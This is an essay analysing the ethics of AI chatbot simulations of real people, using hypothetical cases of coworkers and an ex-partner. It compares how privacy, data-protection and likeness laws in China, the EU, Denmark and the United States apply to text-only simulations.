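Warren and Brandeis argued in *The Right to Privacy* (1890) that a published story can violate a person's privacy whether or not it is true. Gossip columns and quick cameras had begun to expose people's private lives, and libel law, they said, protected only reputation, whereas a right to privacy would protect the person from exposure itself. They thought people had a right not only to stop others from misrepresenting their private life but "to prevent its being depicted at all".

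Warren and Brandeis gave the example of a man who mentions in a letter to his son that he did not dine with his wife one day. Someone who obtains the letter lawfully still may not publish it or even report its contents, because the law protects the domestic fact, not the man's prose. Helen's coworkers also obtained her messages lawfully. But Warren and Brandeis were writing about publication, and they expected the law to ignore most spoken gossip as too trivial. Their proposed rule therefore does not cover a coworker who keeps the answer about epilepsy to himself, although their reasons for the rule still apply to him.

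American law later treated the two kinds of answer as separate wrongs. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) lists the four invasions of privacy that the legal scholar William Prosser identified in 1960, which include disclosing embarrassing private facts and placing someone in a false light. If the coworkers posted their screenshots publicly, Helen would have a complaint about both answers, disclosure of private facts for the true one about epilepsy and false light for the false one about drinking.

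A true answer takes away Helen's control over who knows about her illness and when they find out. She may have planned to tell her manager after a decision about her promotion, with a doctor's letter and a plan for bad days. If she reveals the illness herself, she can also correct misunderstandings and ask for discretion. Telling someone is also a sign of trust. *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated* (Young, 2026) draws on the philosopher James Rachels, who argued that people need control over access to themselves to have different kinds of relationships. Helen's sister knows about the epilepsy because Helen chose to tell her. If the whole office knows too, Helen can no longer bring a friend there closer by telling them.

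### Losing the power to refuse

Warren and Brandeis also observed that the law can never compel people to express their thoughts and feelings, except on the witness stand. If a coworker asks Helen directly whether she is ill, she can change the subject or ask why he wants to know. She also learns that he has been speculating about her health, and may think less of him for it. If he asks a simulation of her instead, he gets an answer without her knowing that he asked.

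Helen can still refuse to answer in person, but her refusal no longer keeps him from knowing. The more reliable the simulation is, the more she has lost. He would have learned nothing about her from answers no better than coin tosses, whatever he believed, but if the answers were nearly always right, refusing would hide very little from him.

Even a faithful simulation of Helen can reveal what she would refuse to tell a coworker. Helen tells people at work that she takes the bus because she likes to read, and a faithful simulation of her talking to a coworker would give the same excuse. The real Helen can see who is asking, but the coworker can tell the simulation that he is her sister, or that ten years have passed and she no longer minds who knows. The better the model imitates how she talks to different people, the better this trick works, because the coworker gets whatever the model can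 infer that she would tell her sister. If he still gets an excuse, he can delete it and ask again as often as he likes.

### What others can do with a good prediction

Young distinguishes three kinds of access to a person. Surveillance lets someone observe her, and profiling lets them infer things about her. A simulation adds what he calls relational access, the ability to interact with a stand-in for her. The user can test her reactions, change the circumstances and repeat the encounter without her taking part.

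An accurate prediction can be helpful, as when a friend realizes that Helen would hate a surprise party and doesn't throw one. Being predictable becomes a weakness when the person predicting her wants something that is bad for her, especially if she cannot predict them equally well.

Bargaining is the simplest case. Suppose Helen applies for a job at a company that would pay up to $58,000, and she would accept $50,000. If neither side knows the other's limit, they might settle at around $54,000. But suppose the hiring manager simulates her, correctly predicts that she would take $50,000 because the office is on her bus route and she can no longer drive, and offers her that amount. She earns about $4,000 a year less, although nobody has lied about her and the manager has kept her secret.

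A wrong prediction could help or hurt her. If the simulation predicted that she would hold out for $56,000, she would probably earn more. If it predicted $46,000, she would turn down the offer, and the company might hire someone else before discovering the mistake. An accurate simulation spares her this risk but lets the company keep the whole benefit of the deal.

Current models may not be accurate enough to give the manager a precise salary figure, since the Stanford simulations predicted people's choices about money poorly. But he doesn't need one if he has already learned from the answer about epilepsy why she needs a job on a bus route.

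An accurate simulation also lets someone rehearse persuasion. In an ordinary conversation, each clumsy attempt to talk Helen into something makes her more wary of the next. A coworker who wants her to take over his weekend shifts can first try flattery, guilt and an appeal to fairness on a simulation of her. She hears only the version that worked and may think the request is spontaneous.

Accuracy matters most when someone is trying to find the person being simulated. A stalker who learns that Helen has epilepsy can work out that she doesn't drive and will be waiting at a bus stop every morning. The false answer that she drinks might send him to a bar she never visits.

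### Why Helen cannot simply correct the record

The drinking answer may be no easier for Helen to deal with, even though she can truthfully deny it. Her coworkers have also noticed that she has missed Mondays and takes the bus. If she denies that she drinks, somebody may ask why she stopped driving. An honest explanation would reveal her epilepsy, and without one she would sound like a heavy drinker denying it.

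| What Helen does | After the false answer about drinking | After the true answer about epilepsy |
|---|---|---|
| Denies it | She is telling the truth, but the missed Mondays remain unexplained | She is lying and may have to keep lying |
| Explains everything | She clears her name by revealing the epilepsy | She confirms what she wanted to keep private |
| Refuses to discuss it | People may think she drinks | People may think she has epilepsy |

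She might try denying whatever is false and refusing to discuss whatever is true. This works only until people notice the pattern and start treating a refusal as confirmation. To keep her refusals from revealing what is true, she would also have to refuse to discuss the false claims, which would leave them unchallenged and damage her reputation.

Rini and Cohen argue that illocutionary harm can happen even when the invented words are true. In 2001 a tabloid published genuine photos of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend. She was determined never to deny being gay but did not feel able to talk about it, so she avoided the subject with reporters for several years. Rini and Cohen imagine that someone had instead made a fake video of her proudly announcing that she was gay. The respectable press would have treated the video as news unless she disowned it, and if she disowned it, she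 would have had to confirm or deny what it claimed.

Their example from fiction involves only text. In Kristen Roupenian's short story "Cat Person", Margot has been ignoring messages from a man she no longer wants to see. A friend takes her phone and tells him bluntly, in Margot's name, to stop texting. Margot is horrified, but the message expresses what she feels, so she cannot bring herself to disown it. She has lost the chance to say it more kindly, or not to say it at all. An accurate simulation could put Helen in the same position by expressing something true about her in words she would not have chosen.

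The English Court of Appeal faced a version of this problem in *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006). Niema Ash had written a book about her former friend, the folk singer Loreena McKennitt, which covered a dispute over a house and McKennitt's health after her fiancé drowned. The trial judge found most or all of the book's allegations about the dispute untrue. Ash's lawyer argued that she could not have breached a confidence by publishing something false. The appeal judges disagreed, and one called truth or falsity "an irrelevant inquiry" in deciding whether information deserves protection. The media law blog Inforrm (2010) describes a similar case, in which a court treated largely false allegations of adultery as an unjustified interference with private life.

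The rule makes sense for someone in Helen's position. If privacy covered only true statements, McKennitt would have had to confirm each secret to protect it. The trial judge avoided a similar problem by describing the private material only in general terms and putting the details in a confidential appendix, but Helen has no comparable way to explain herself to an office.

*Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) argues that a fabricated sexual image wrongs the person it shows but does not violate their privacy, because nobody has intruded on anything real. By the same reasoning, the answer about Helen's drinking cannot violate her privacy, because she has no drinking problem to expose. This seems right about the answer itself, but it leaves out what happens afterwards, when Helen can clear her name only by revealing a real secret.

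### People imagine one another all the time

Either coworker could have imagined a conversation in which Helen admitted everything, and nobody thinks he would have needed her permission. So it may seem odd that he should need it to have the same conversation with a chatbot.

The philosopher Carl Öhman raised a sexual version of this problem, which he called the pervert's dilemma. Most people accept private sexual fantasies about others but condemn a pornographic deepfake, even one its maker could never show to anybody. Öhman answers that the deepfake cannot be judged apart from a wider practice that degrades women. Kirkpatrick agrees that this practice often makes such videos worse, but replies that a deepfake would also wrong a rich and powerful man, so the practice cannot be the whole explanation.

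Something like Öhman's answer applies to Helen's office. Coworkers, like couples, would write less openly if they expected others to simulate them. This gives the office a reason to discourage the practice, but it doesn't explain why Helen in particular has a complaint.

Kirkpatrick's own answer is that depicting someone differs from simulating them. People may show a hairdresser a stranger's photo, paint a celebrity's portrait from a picture, or fantasize about someone in a yearbook. He argues that the result in these cases comes from their own skill or imagination. A deepfake instead uses a person's face or voice as raw material for a performance that seems to be the person's own. He thinks this violates the person's interest in having authority over how others use their identity, even if the file stays private.

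His argument is about faces and voices, but much of it carries over to text. The model uses Helen's messages to produce new ones that seem to be hers. Benn points out that a photograph of a person both looks like them and physically originated with them. Similarly, Helen's chats sound like her, and she wrote them. The argument is weaker for a simulation built only from a coworker's description, because the person being simulated didn't write the source material.

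The distinction between using one's own skill and using software is less convincing. A forger who copies Helen's handwriting perfectly relies on his own skill, and he still wrongs her. A coworker who writes out his imagined conversation in a notebook has created something outside his mind, but hardly anyone would object unless he showed it to people.

A better distinction is that the coworker's imagination can draw only on what he already knows or believes. A model can connect a remark about the bus with medical facts he doesn't know and suggest an illness that had not occurred to him. He also knows that he made up the imagined yes, but he may treat the simulated one as evidence. On this view, the difference between simulating and imagining someone grows as models improve.

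This reply is weaker if the coworker uses a simulation only to practice apologizing to Helen and asks it nothing about her secrets. He is then doing something close to imagining her, and Young accepts that nobody has a right not to be imagined.

### A simulation that nobody sees

Another objection is that a simulation cannot hurt someone who never finds out about it. Suppose the coworker runs the model offline, asks about epilepsy once, deletes everything and never mentions it.

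Helen could still suffer harm without knowing it. If the coworker quietly recommends somebody else for a project because he thinks she might have a seizure, she loses the project whether or not she learns why. The objection therefore works only if he also treats her exactly as he did before. He may sincerely intend to, but he cannot choose to forget what he has learned, and nobody can know beforehand that it will never influence him.

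If a simulation is never shared, several philosophers who condemn sharing deepfakes would find it hard to say what is wrong with it. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) objects to digital representations that disregard a person's will and go against their sense of self. Kirkpatrick argues that her view explains what is wrong with showing a deepfake to others but not with merely making one. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins, whom he quotes, find it "not obvious" that someone who makes a pornographic deepfake and keeps it to himself does anything inherently wrong.

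Kirkpatrick thinks such a person does, because people can be wronged without being harmed. An intruder who walks through your house while you are out and disturbs nothing has wronged you. So has someone who secretly photographs you after promising not to, even if nobody ever sees the picture. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick argues that these acts are wrongs because people have an interest in deciding what others may do to them or their property, apart from any benefit this brings.

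He also gives an example in which accuracy is no excuse. A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B first steals A's checkbook and forges a check for exactly £50. B has received only what he was owed, but he has still wronged A, because it was for A to write the check. Similarly, the epilepsy answer is correct, but it was for Helen to give it.

These examples are good evidence that wrongs without harm exist, but weaker evidence that a private simulation is one of them. People generally agree that they have rights over their homes and signatures, but disagree about whether they have a similar right over imitations of themselves. Kirkpatrick admits that people's intuitions about private deepfakes conflict and describes the result as a stalemate.

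Helen's case may be most like the broken promise. If she wrote to the coworker in confidence, he already owed her some discretion, and he used her trust to find out what she had chosen not to tell him. This is like reading a page of someone's diary and putting it back. It wrongs her even if it has no further consequences, and explaining why doesn't require a new right over imitations.

The argument is weaker if he used only her public posts. Young considers a private simulation that its maker deletes and the person simulated never discovers. He concludes that it may still infringe a right not to be simulated, but only weakly, and that other interests could easily outweigh this. That seems reasonable, since a woman rehearsing an argument with a violent former partner has a much stronger reason to simulate someone than a curious coworker does.

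### Does accuracy at least prevent falsehood?

If people are going to simulate Helen anyway, she may seem better off with an accurate simulation. The epilepsy answer might bring her sympathy and a lift to work, while the drinking answer might lose her a promotion. If asked about drinking, an accurate simulation would also answer no, which could clear her of an unfair suspicion. Some people would gladly give up a little privacy for that benefit.

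However, people believe a simulation more readily as it improves. Suppose users ask a simulation of Helen 100 questions about her private life. An early version answers 60 correctly, but it makes such obvious mistakes that users believe only one answer in five, whether right or wrong. A later version answers 90 correctly. Users have tested it on things they already know, such as her job and favorite films, and now believe nine answers in ten.

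| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers that users believe | 8 | 9 |
| Correct answers that users believe | 12 | 81 |

The later version makes a quarter as many mistakes, but it leaves users with slightly more false beliefs about Helen and reveals almost seven times as many true things about her. The numbers are invented, and false beliefs would eventually fall if accuracy kept rising, though not to zero, because even a perfect imitation of Helen would repeat her excuse about the bus. Still, the example shows that a more accurate simulation can expose far more of a person's life without reducing the number of false beliefs people hold about her.

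The objection also assumes that a true belief about Helen is better for her than a false one, but she might disagree. If she has applied for a job that involves working alone at night, she may prefer a vague rumor about drinking to a correct report of epilepsy, because she can live down only the rumor. Others might think she has chosen badly, but a coworker who simulates her makes a choice that should be hers.

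### How the harms change with fidelity

Fidelity affects the harms in different ways. The table covers a simulation that becomes more accurate about both private facts and Helen's style. If only the style improves, people will believe more of its answers even though those answers are no more accurate about private facts.

| Harm to Helen | As fidelity rises |
|---|---|
| People believe false things about her | Shrinks in the end, but may first grow as people trust the simulation more |
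| People blame her for admissions that are untrue | Shrinks in the same uneven way |
| She loses control over who knows her secrets | Grows |
| Her refusal to answer stops protecting her | Grows |
| Others exploit accurate predictions of what she will do | Grows |
| She has to deny, explain or stay silent | Does not depend on whether the answer is true, only on whether people take it seriously |
| Someone uses her words and identity without permission | Does not depend on fidelity |

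A clear label on each reply would help with some of these harms. If both coworkers' screenshots were labeled "AI simulation", fewer people would think that Helen had confessed to anything, and she would have less to deny. But Kirkpatrick argues that a disclaimer does not excuse an unauthorized deepfake, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it acceptable. A label also would not make the epilepsy answer less true, and a manager who knew that such simulations were usually right might still act on that answer.

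## What the law gives the simulated person in China, Europe and the United States

A simulation can wrong someone without giving them a legal claim. A claim usually depends on facts such as whether the user published anything, whether the result looks or sounds like the person, and what the company running the model did with the data.

An invented case makes the three legal systems easier to compare. Daniel exports two years of chats with his former girlfriend Anna, uploads them to a commercial chatbot and builds a simulation that answers under her name. It has no voice and no picture of her. He talks to it alone for a month, then puts it on a website where anyone can question it. One visitor reads in its replies that Anna takes antidepressants, which is true and comes from a message she sent Daniel. Another reads that she cheated on him, which the model made up. Anna is not famous, and Daniel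 makes no money from the site.

### China: the exemption for family affairs and the AI companion ruling

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers any recorded information about an identifiable person. It classes health information as sensitive. Anyone who makes personal information public needs the person's separate consent, meaning consent specifically to its publication. The law has no special category for inferences, but its definition of personal information probably covers those a model makes about Anna.

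However, Article 72 exempts individuals who process personal information for personal or family affairs. This exemption probably covers Daniel's month of private conversations. It would not cover a company that simulates a former employee, even if the company has a claim to the work messages. Daniel probably loses the exemption when he opens the simulation to the public, because an open website is hard to describe as a personal or family affair, but the law does not define the boundary.

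The Civil Code has no such exemption. It forbids organizations and individuals from processing someone's private information without that person's explicit consent, unless another law allows it. Read literally, this rule might make Daniel liable from the first evening, because Anna never agreed to this use of what she told him about her medication. A court could well reply that she gave him the information herself and that nobody else has seen it. Once he publishes the simulation, she has a much better case. She could claim a breach of privacy over the antidepressants and damage to her reputation over the invented affair.

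The closest Chinese ruling concerns a bookkeeping app that also let users create an AI companion and choose its name, picture and relationship to them. Many chose a public figure, identified in the official summary only by the surname He, and uploaded photos of him. The company sorted the companions by identity and recommended them to other users. It also let users "train" a companion by contributing text and pictures for its replies.

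The company argued that it merely supplied technology and that its users had created the character. The Beijing Internet Court disagreed, because the company, through its design and algorithms, had encouraged and organized users' uploads and used them to provide a main function of the app. The court held the company responsible as a content provider. It found the company had infringed He's rights to his name and likeness, as well as his general personality rights, which protect a person's freedom and dignity. The Supreme People's Court published the decision as a model case in April 2022.

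The ruling helps Anna because the court considered the whole character, including its personality, and not just the photos. But the plaintiff, He, was well known, and users had uploaded many pictures of him. To protect Anna, a court would have to extend the reasoning to a woman who is not well known and whom the simulation imitates only in words.

The ruling would also apply more easily to some providers than to others. *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook published by the Beijing authorities, describes a copyright dispute over an AI image platform whose users had uploaded pictures of a famous cartoon character and trained small models on them. The court held that the users were the direct infringers, since they had supplied the pictures and decided what to generate and share. The platform was liable only for failing to take enough care to prevent infringement, and paid 30,000 yuan (about $4,000) of the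 300,000 the rights holder had demanded. A general chatbot that Daniel used for his simulation would resemble this platform. A site that invites people to upload their exes' data and promotes the most popular simulations would be closer to the companion app.

Adding a cloned voice might help Anna less than one would expect. Chinese law protects a person's voice much as it protects their likeness, but in another case from the casebook, a voice actor named Shi lost a claim against a company whose app offered an AI voice that he thought was a copy of his. Shi had software comparisons that rated the voices 88% to 95% similar, but the company showed that the same software rated a man's and a woman's voices more than 60% similar. The court gave the scores little weight. It asked whether ordinary people could identify Shi just by listening, and decided that they could not.

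This test suits deciding whether a company is exploiting a famous voice, but it works poorly for a private individual. Hardly anyone in the general public could identify Anna by ear, but her mother and coworkers could do so at once, and their opinion of her matters most. In the commentary on Shi's case, the company's own lawyer suggests judging professional voices by whether people in the industry would recognize them. A court could similarly ask whether Anna's acquaintances would recognize her.

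### China's rules on companions and virtual humans

China's newer Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, apply more directly to simulations. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They include text-only services, so a commercial app that simulates exes would be covered even without a face or voice.

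However, the rules mainly protect the user. Providers have to remind users that they are talking to AI, watch for signs of dependence and make it easy to leave. They may not offer minors a virtual partner, which rules out a simulated ex. The user can copy and delete the chat history, and the provider may share it with others if the user explicitly agrees. Latham & Watkins reads the rules as also requiring the user's consent to train on sensitive information in the chats, so Daniel could agree to training on a conversation about Anna's antidepressants. The Personal Information Protection Law still applies to the provider and requires consent from the person the information is about, but a company that follows only the new rules could easily overlook this.

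Anna gets some indirect protection. Providers may not generate content that defames people or infringes their lawful rights, and they must obtain training data lawfully. If a provider refuses to correct violations, the authorities can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and order it to stop the service. These rules don't require the provider to ask Anna before simulating her or to tell her afterwards.

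The rules also leave out much of what people use. They exclude work assistants, probably including Colleague.skill, and apply only to services offered to the public. People run Ex.skill themselves, so it is unclear who the provider would be. Daniel might become a provider by opening his simulation to everyone, but the rules require a safety assessment before launch, so they were clearly written with companies in mind.

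On April 3, 2026, China's internet regulator published draft measures on "digital virtual humans" that would do more for Anna if they applied to her. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026) reports that providers would need separate consent before using sensitive personal information to model someone. If the person withdrew consent, the provider would have to delete the information, could not keep it in any form, and would normally have to remove the virtual human too. This is close to what a simulated person would want, because deleting only the source material might leave the imitation running.

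But the draft covers only virtual figures that simulate human appearance. *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (Ma, 2026) quotes the definition, which treats voice, behavior and personality as features that such a figure may also have. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* (2026) describes the definition the same way. Daniel's simulation has no appearance, so the draft would not cover it. The consultation closed on May 6, and the measures still appear to be a draft as of early December 2026.

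### Europe: when a household activity stops being one

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, does not apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence, address books and social networking as examples. Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union, made under an earlier law with the same exemption, show how far the exemption extends.

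In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, who prepared people for confirmation in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home that described her and 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way, with their jobs, hobbies and some phone numbers. She wrote that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half time on medical grounds. Lindqvist had not asked her colleagues' permission, and she took the pages down when she learned that some objected. A Swedish court fined her 4,000 kronor. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that the household exemption did not protect her, because she had put the information on the internet, where an indefinite number of people could read it. It also held that the foot injury counted as health data.

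The ruling fits the second half of Anna's case almost exactly. When Daniel opens the simulation to the public, he becomes responsible under the GDPR for what it discloses. He needs a legal basis for using Anna's data, and in practice he would need her explicit consent to use information about her health. Good intentions and lack of profit do not exempt him, just as they did not exempt Lindqvist. Showing the simulation to two friends would be a harder case, because they are not an indefinite number of people.

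František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his eaves after repeated attacks on his family and home. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom complained that the filming was unlawful. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not apply because the camera filmed a public space, so the activity was not "purely" personal. The court added that Ryneš's interest in protecting his family could still help to justify the recording.

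Daniel's month of private use is probably still exempt after Ryneš, because the chats were already his and he was not watching anyone. A man who feeds his ex's new posts into a simulation every night has a weaker claim to the exemption, since he keeps collecting information about her from outside his home. Her lawyer could compare this to pointing a camera at her door, though his could answer that reading a public profile is ordinary social networking, which the preamble mentions. The Court of Justice has not settled the question, and an ex who did not know about the simulation could not bring a case about it.

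### What the provider owes Anna under the GDPR

Even when the exemption covers Daniel, it does not cover the company whose chatbot he uses. The preamble to the GDPR says that the law still applies to those who provide the means for people's household activities. The company might argue that it only processes the chats on Daniel's behalf, but it cannot say this about anything it does with them for its own purposes, such as training a new model.

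The provider then needs its own legal basis for using Anna's data. It cannot rely on its contract with Daniel, because the GDPR allows this only when the person whose data is used is a party to the contract. The provider could claim a legitimate interest, but it would have to weigh that against Anna's interests and what she could reasonably expect. She would hardly have expected a private message to become training data. A legitimate interest is also not enough for health data and other sensitive categories, which require explicit consent or another of a short list of exceptions.

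Read literally, that rule would stop a chatbot company from answering someone who asks how to support a mother with cancer, because the question includes health data about a person who has not consented. That would hurt the user and, quite possibly, the mother. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem with search engines, which cannot check every page on the web for sensitive data before listing it. In 2019 it held that they have to comply within the limits of their powers, which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. If courts treat chatbots the same way, the company would owe Anna little until she complained.

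The Court of Justice was stricter in a more recent case, Russmedia, decided in December 2025. Someone had posted a false advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace saying that a woman offered sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had already spread. The court held that the operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and checked that each one came from the person it described or had that person's explicit consent. A website that hosts simulations of named people for anyone to use looks more like this marketplace than like a search engine, because it has some control over what it publishes and could ask whether the person has agreed. A chatbot company that only answers Daniel in private publishes nothing, so the ruling is less relevant to it.

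### Guesses count as sensitive data

Europe has not adopted the proposed right to reasonable inferences, but its courts have begun to treat some inferences like disclosed facts. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded organization to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner. The authorities would have published the declaration online. Readers can often infer someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name itself is not sensitive. The Court of Justice held that publishing information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data.

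In a case about Meta the following year, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The protection would therefore cover both of the simulation's statements about Anna, including the false one about an affair. The statement about antidepressants concerns her health, and the one about the affair concerns her sex life, which is also a protected category. As in the English case about Loreena McKennitt, Anna would not have to say which one is true.

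This reasoning could make nearly all data sensitive if taken to its limit, because a capable model can infer something intimate from a shopping list. Courts will probably need a way to separate a real disclosure from a remote possibility. Anna's case would not test that limit, since the simulation states both claims outright. The larger obstacle is that these rulings bind only people and companies subject to the GDPR. If Daniel is at home when he asks the simulation about Anna's health, and he keeps the answer to himself, the household exemption still covers him.

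### Rights that require knowing

On paper, Anna has several rights against the provider. She can ask for a copy of her data, have errors corrected, object to the processing and, in many circumstances, have the data erased. The provider normally has a month to answer. She can complain to a regulator or sue for compensation, and GDPR fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

She has to know that the simulation exists before she can use any of these rights against the right company. She could ask every large chatbot provider whether anyone has uploaded her messages, but the messages are stored under Daniel's account, perhaps with only her first name or a pet name. To find them, the company would have to search other people's conversations and then confirm that she is the Anna in them. It could withhold much of what it found, because the file also contains Daniel's private messages.

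Under the GDPR, a company that obtains someone's personal data from another source normally has to tell that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of users will argue, with some justification, that identifying and contacting everyone they mention would take disproportionate effort. To notify Anna, it would have to read Daniel's chats closely enough to work out who she is and how to reach her, which would also invade privacy. The argument is much weaker for a service built to simulate exes, because its users tell it at the start whom they want to simulate.

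Access can be difficult even for someone who knows exactly what to ask for. In one case in the Beijing casebook, a man asked a video app for his own viewing history under China's law. The company first replied that it had no such function, then sent part of the history 107 days after his request, the day before the trial. The first court found this timely because the law set no deadline. The appeal court upheld the result but criticized the "mechanical" reply and made the company pay the 300-yuan court fee. He had an account, a known request date and a lawyer, whereas Anna would be asking about a file in someone else's account.

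### Denmark's right to one's own body and voice

Denmark is trying to give people a right against realistic imitations of themselves. Its government agreed on the plan with six opposition parties in June 2025, but the expected start date has slipped more than once. Mondaq's *A New Sense Of Self*, written about an earlier draft, gave the date as March 31, 2026. A general election then intervened. IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?* (2026) reports that Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill, L 49, on October 8, 2026, and that it had its first reading in parliament on October 22. The bill then went to committee. RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana* gives January 1, 2027 as the planned start if parliament passes it.

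The bill would add a section 73a to the Copyright Act, banning anyone from publishing realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements without consent. Everyone, including foreigners, would have this right until 50 years after their death. People could withdraw their consent to future publication, and whoever published the imitation would have to prove that the person had agreed. Someone whose rights were infringed could seek compensation and a court order for removal, but the section would carry no criminal penalty. Satire and parody would remain lawful unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or interests.

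The bill would not help Anna here, although its burden of proof would be valuable to someone like her, who cannot easily prove that she never agreed to something. The earlier draft referred to "personal, physical characteristics", and Stampe describes the current bill as "about securing the right to one's own body and voice", according to Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*. Anna's spelling, jokes and way of ending an argument are personal characteristics but not physical ones. The bill also does not cover private creation, so Daniel could make even a talking video of her as long as he kept it to himself.

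An older kind of European law may fit a text simulation better. In 1973 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld an award of damages to Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over a magazine's invented interview with her about her private life. The German courts relied on a general right of personality, which does not depend on a face or voice. If a magazine is not allowed to print an invented interview with a person, it is hard to see why a website should be allowed to generate a new one for each visitor. Daniel could reply that his visitors know they are talking to software, whereas the magazine's readers thought Soraya had spoken.

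### The United States: claims that begin with publication

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Anna would have to rely mostly on state law, beginning with the four privacy torts (civil wrongs for which she could sue) that William Prosser identified. These offer her little protection against the month Daniel spent using the simulation privately. The tort of intrusion requires him to invade her private space or affairs, but she sent him the messages herself. The federal cyberstalking statute requires an intent that he probably does not have.

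She has more options after he publishes, though each claim covers only part of what happened:

| Claim | What Anna would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of private facts | He gave publicity to a true private fact, in a way that most people would find highly offensive | The simulation tells one visitor at a time, so he may deny that the fact became public |
| False light | He publicly gave a highly offensive false impression of her, knowingly or recklessly | He did not write the reply about the affair and may not have foreseen it |
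| Appropriation | He used her name or likeness for his own benefit | Many states require a commercial use, and he made no money |
| Defamation | Someone received a false statement of fact that harmed her reputation | A label may persuade the court that nobody took the reply as fact |

Anna's case would be stronger once she complained, because Daniel could hardly deny that he was reckless if he kept the site open after learning that it had invented an affair. Her case also depends on where she lives. Texas does not recognize false light, and New York does not recognize any of the four torts in their general form. It has only a statute against using people in advertising or trade without their consent.

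The right of publicity, a commercial offshoot of appropriation, can protect more than a person's face and voice. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the game-show presenter Vanna White to sue Samsung over an advertisement in which a robot in a wig and gown turned letters on a board, although the robot did not have her face. By that reasoning, a simulation could use Anna's identity through her name and manner alone. She would still have trouble proving that Daniel used her identity commercially. She would have a much easier case against a company that charged visitors to talk to the simulation.

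Copyright law may also help Anna, because the writer of a letter keeps the copyright even though the recipient owns the paper. In 1987 a US appeals court stopped a biography of J. D. Salinger that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters. Anna might be able to sue if the simulation reproduced her longer messages or if Daniel posted the archive. But copyright does not protect her style or the facts of her life, so her claim would be weak if the model only wrote new messages in her manner. Many chat messages are also too short to qualify, and she would normally have to register the messages before going to court.

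### American providers and other people's data

California's consumer privacy law, one of the strongest in the country, applies to larger businesses and not to individuals like Daniel. Its definition of personal information also includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. But its right to deletion covers only information that the business collected *from* the person. The provider collected Anna's messages from Daniel, so she could not use this right to make the provider delete them. She could ask what the provider holds about her, if she knew to ask.

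It is also unclear when providers are liable for what their models write. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for content that somebody else supplied. It would probably protect a site that only hosted Daniel's files. It less clearly protects a chatbot company, because the company's own model wrote the sentence about the affair.

Even without Section 230, Anna might lose. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court rejected his claim in 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT's answers could be wrong and the journalist had not believed this one. Anna could point out that her case differs, because her simulation spoke as her, in the first person, to visitors who had no way to check what it said. But no court appears to have decided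 a case about a text simulation of a private individual.

### The NO FAKES Act

Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right for private citizens as well as celebrities. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate (Donaldson, 2026). In early December it still appears to be waiting for a vote there, and it would also have to pass the House.

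A bill advanced by a US Senate committee would give everyone control over "digital replicas" of themselves. Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice* (2026) explains that individuals and companies could be liable for unauthorized replicas, and platforms could be liable for hosting one if they knew it was unauthorized. A person could demand removal without going to court. If the poster objected, the platform would restore the material unless someone sued within 14 days. A knowingly false objection would cost at least $25,000. News reporting, parody, criticism and some research would be exempt.

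For a private individual, the removal procedure would probably matter more than the right to sue, since few people can afford a federal lawsuit over a former partner's website. But the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" that people can readily identify as someone's voice or visual likeness. Daniel's simulation reproduces neither Anna's voice nor her appearance, so the definition does not cover it, however well it imitates her writing.

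The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office. A text simulation falls outside the bill's definition of a digital replica, so states could probably still regulate it, but Anna's protection would then depend on where she lives.

Federal law on sexual material has the same limit. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to post intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* describes a bill, the DEFIANCE Act, that would let victims sue the people who create or distribute such images. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but the House had not voted on it as of November. Because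 both deal with images, neither would apply if visitors to Daniel's website exchanged explicit messages with the simulated Anna, unless someone added a picture.

### Why laws about faces and voices miss text

If Daniel had a cloned voice read the simulation's replies aloud, the result could fall under the Danish bill and the NO FAKES Act, even though the words, the disclosure about the antidepressants and the invented affair would all be the same. The EU's AI Act similarly limits its definition of a deepfake to image, audio or video content.

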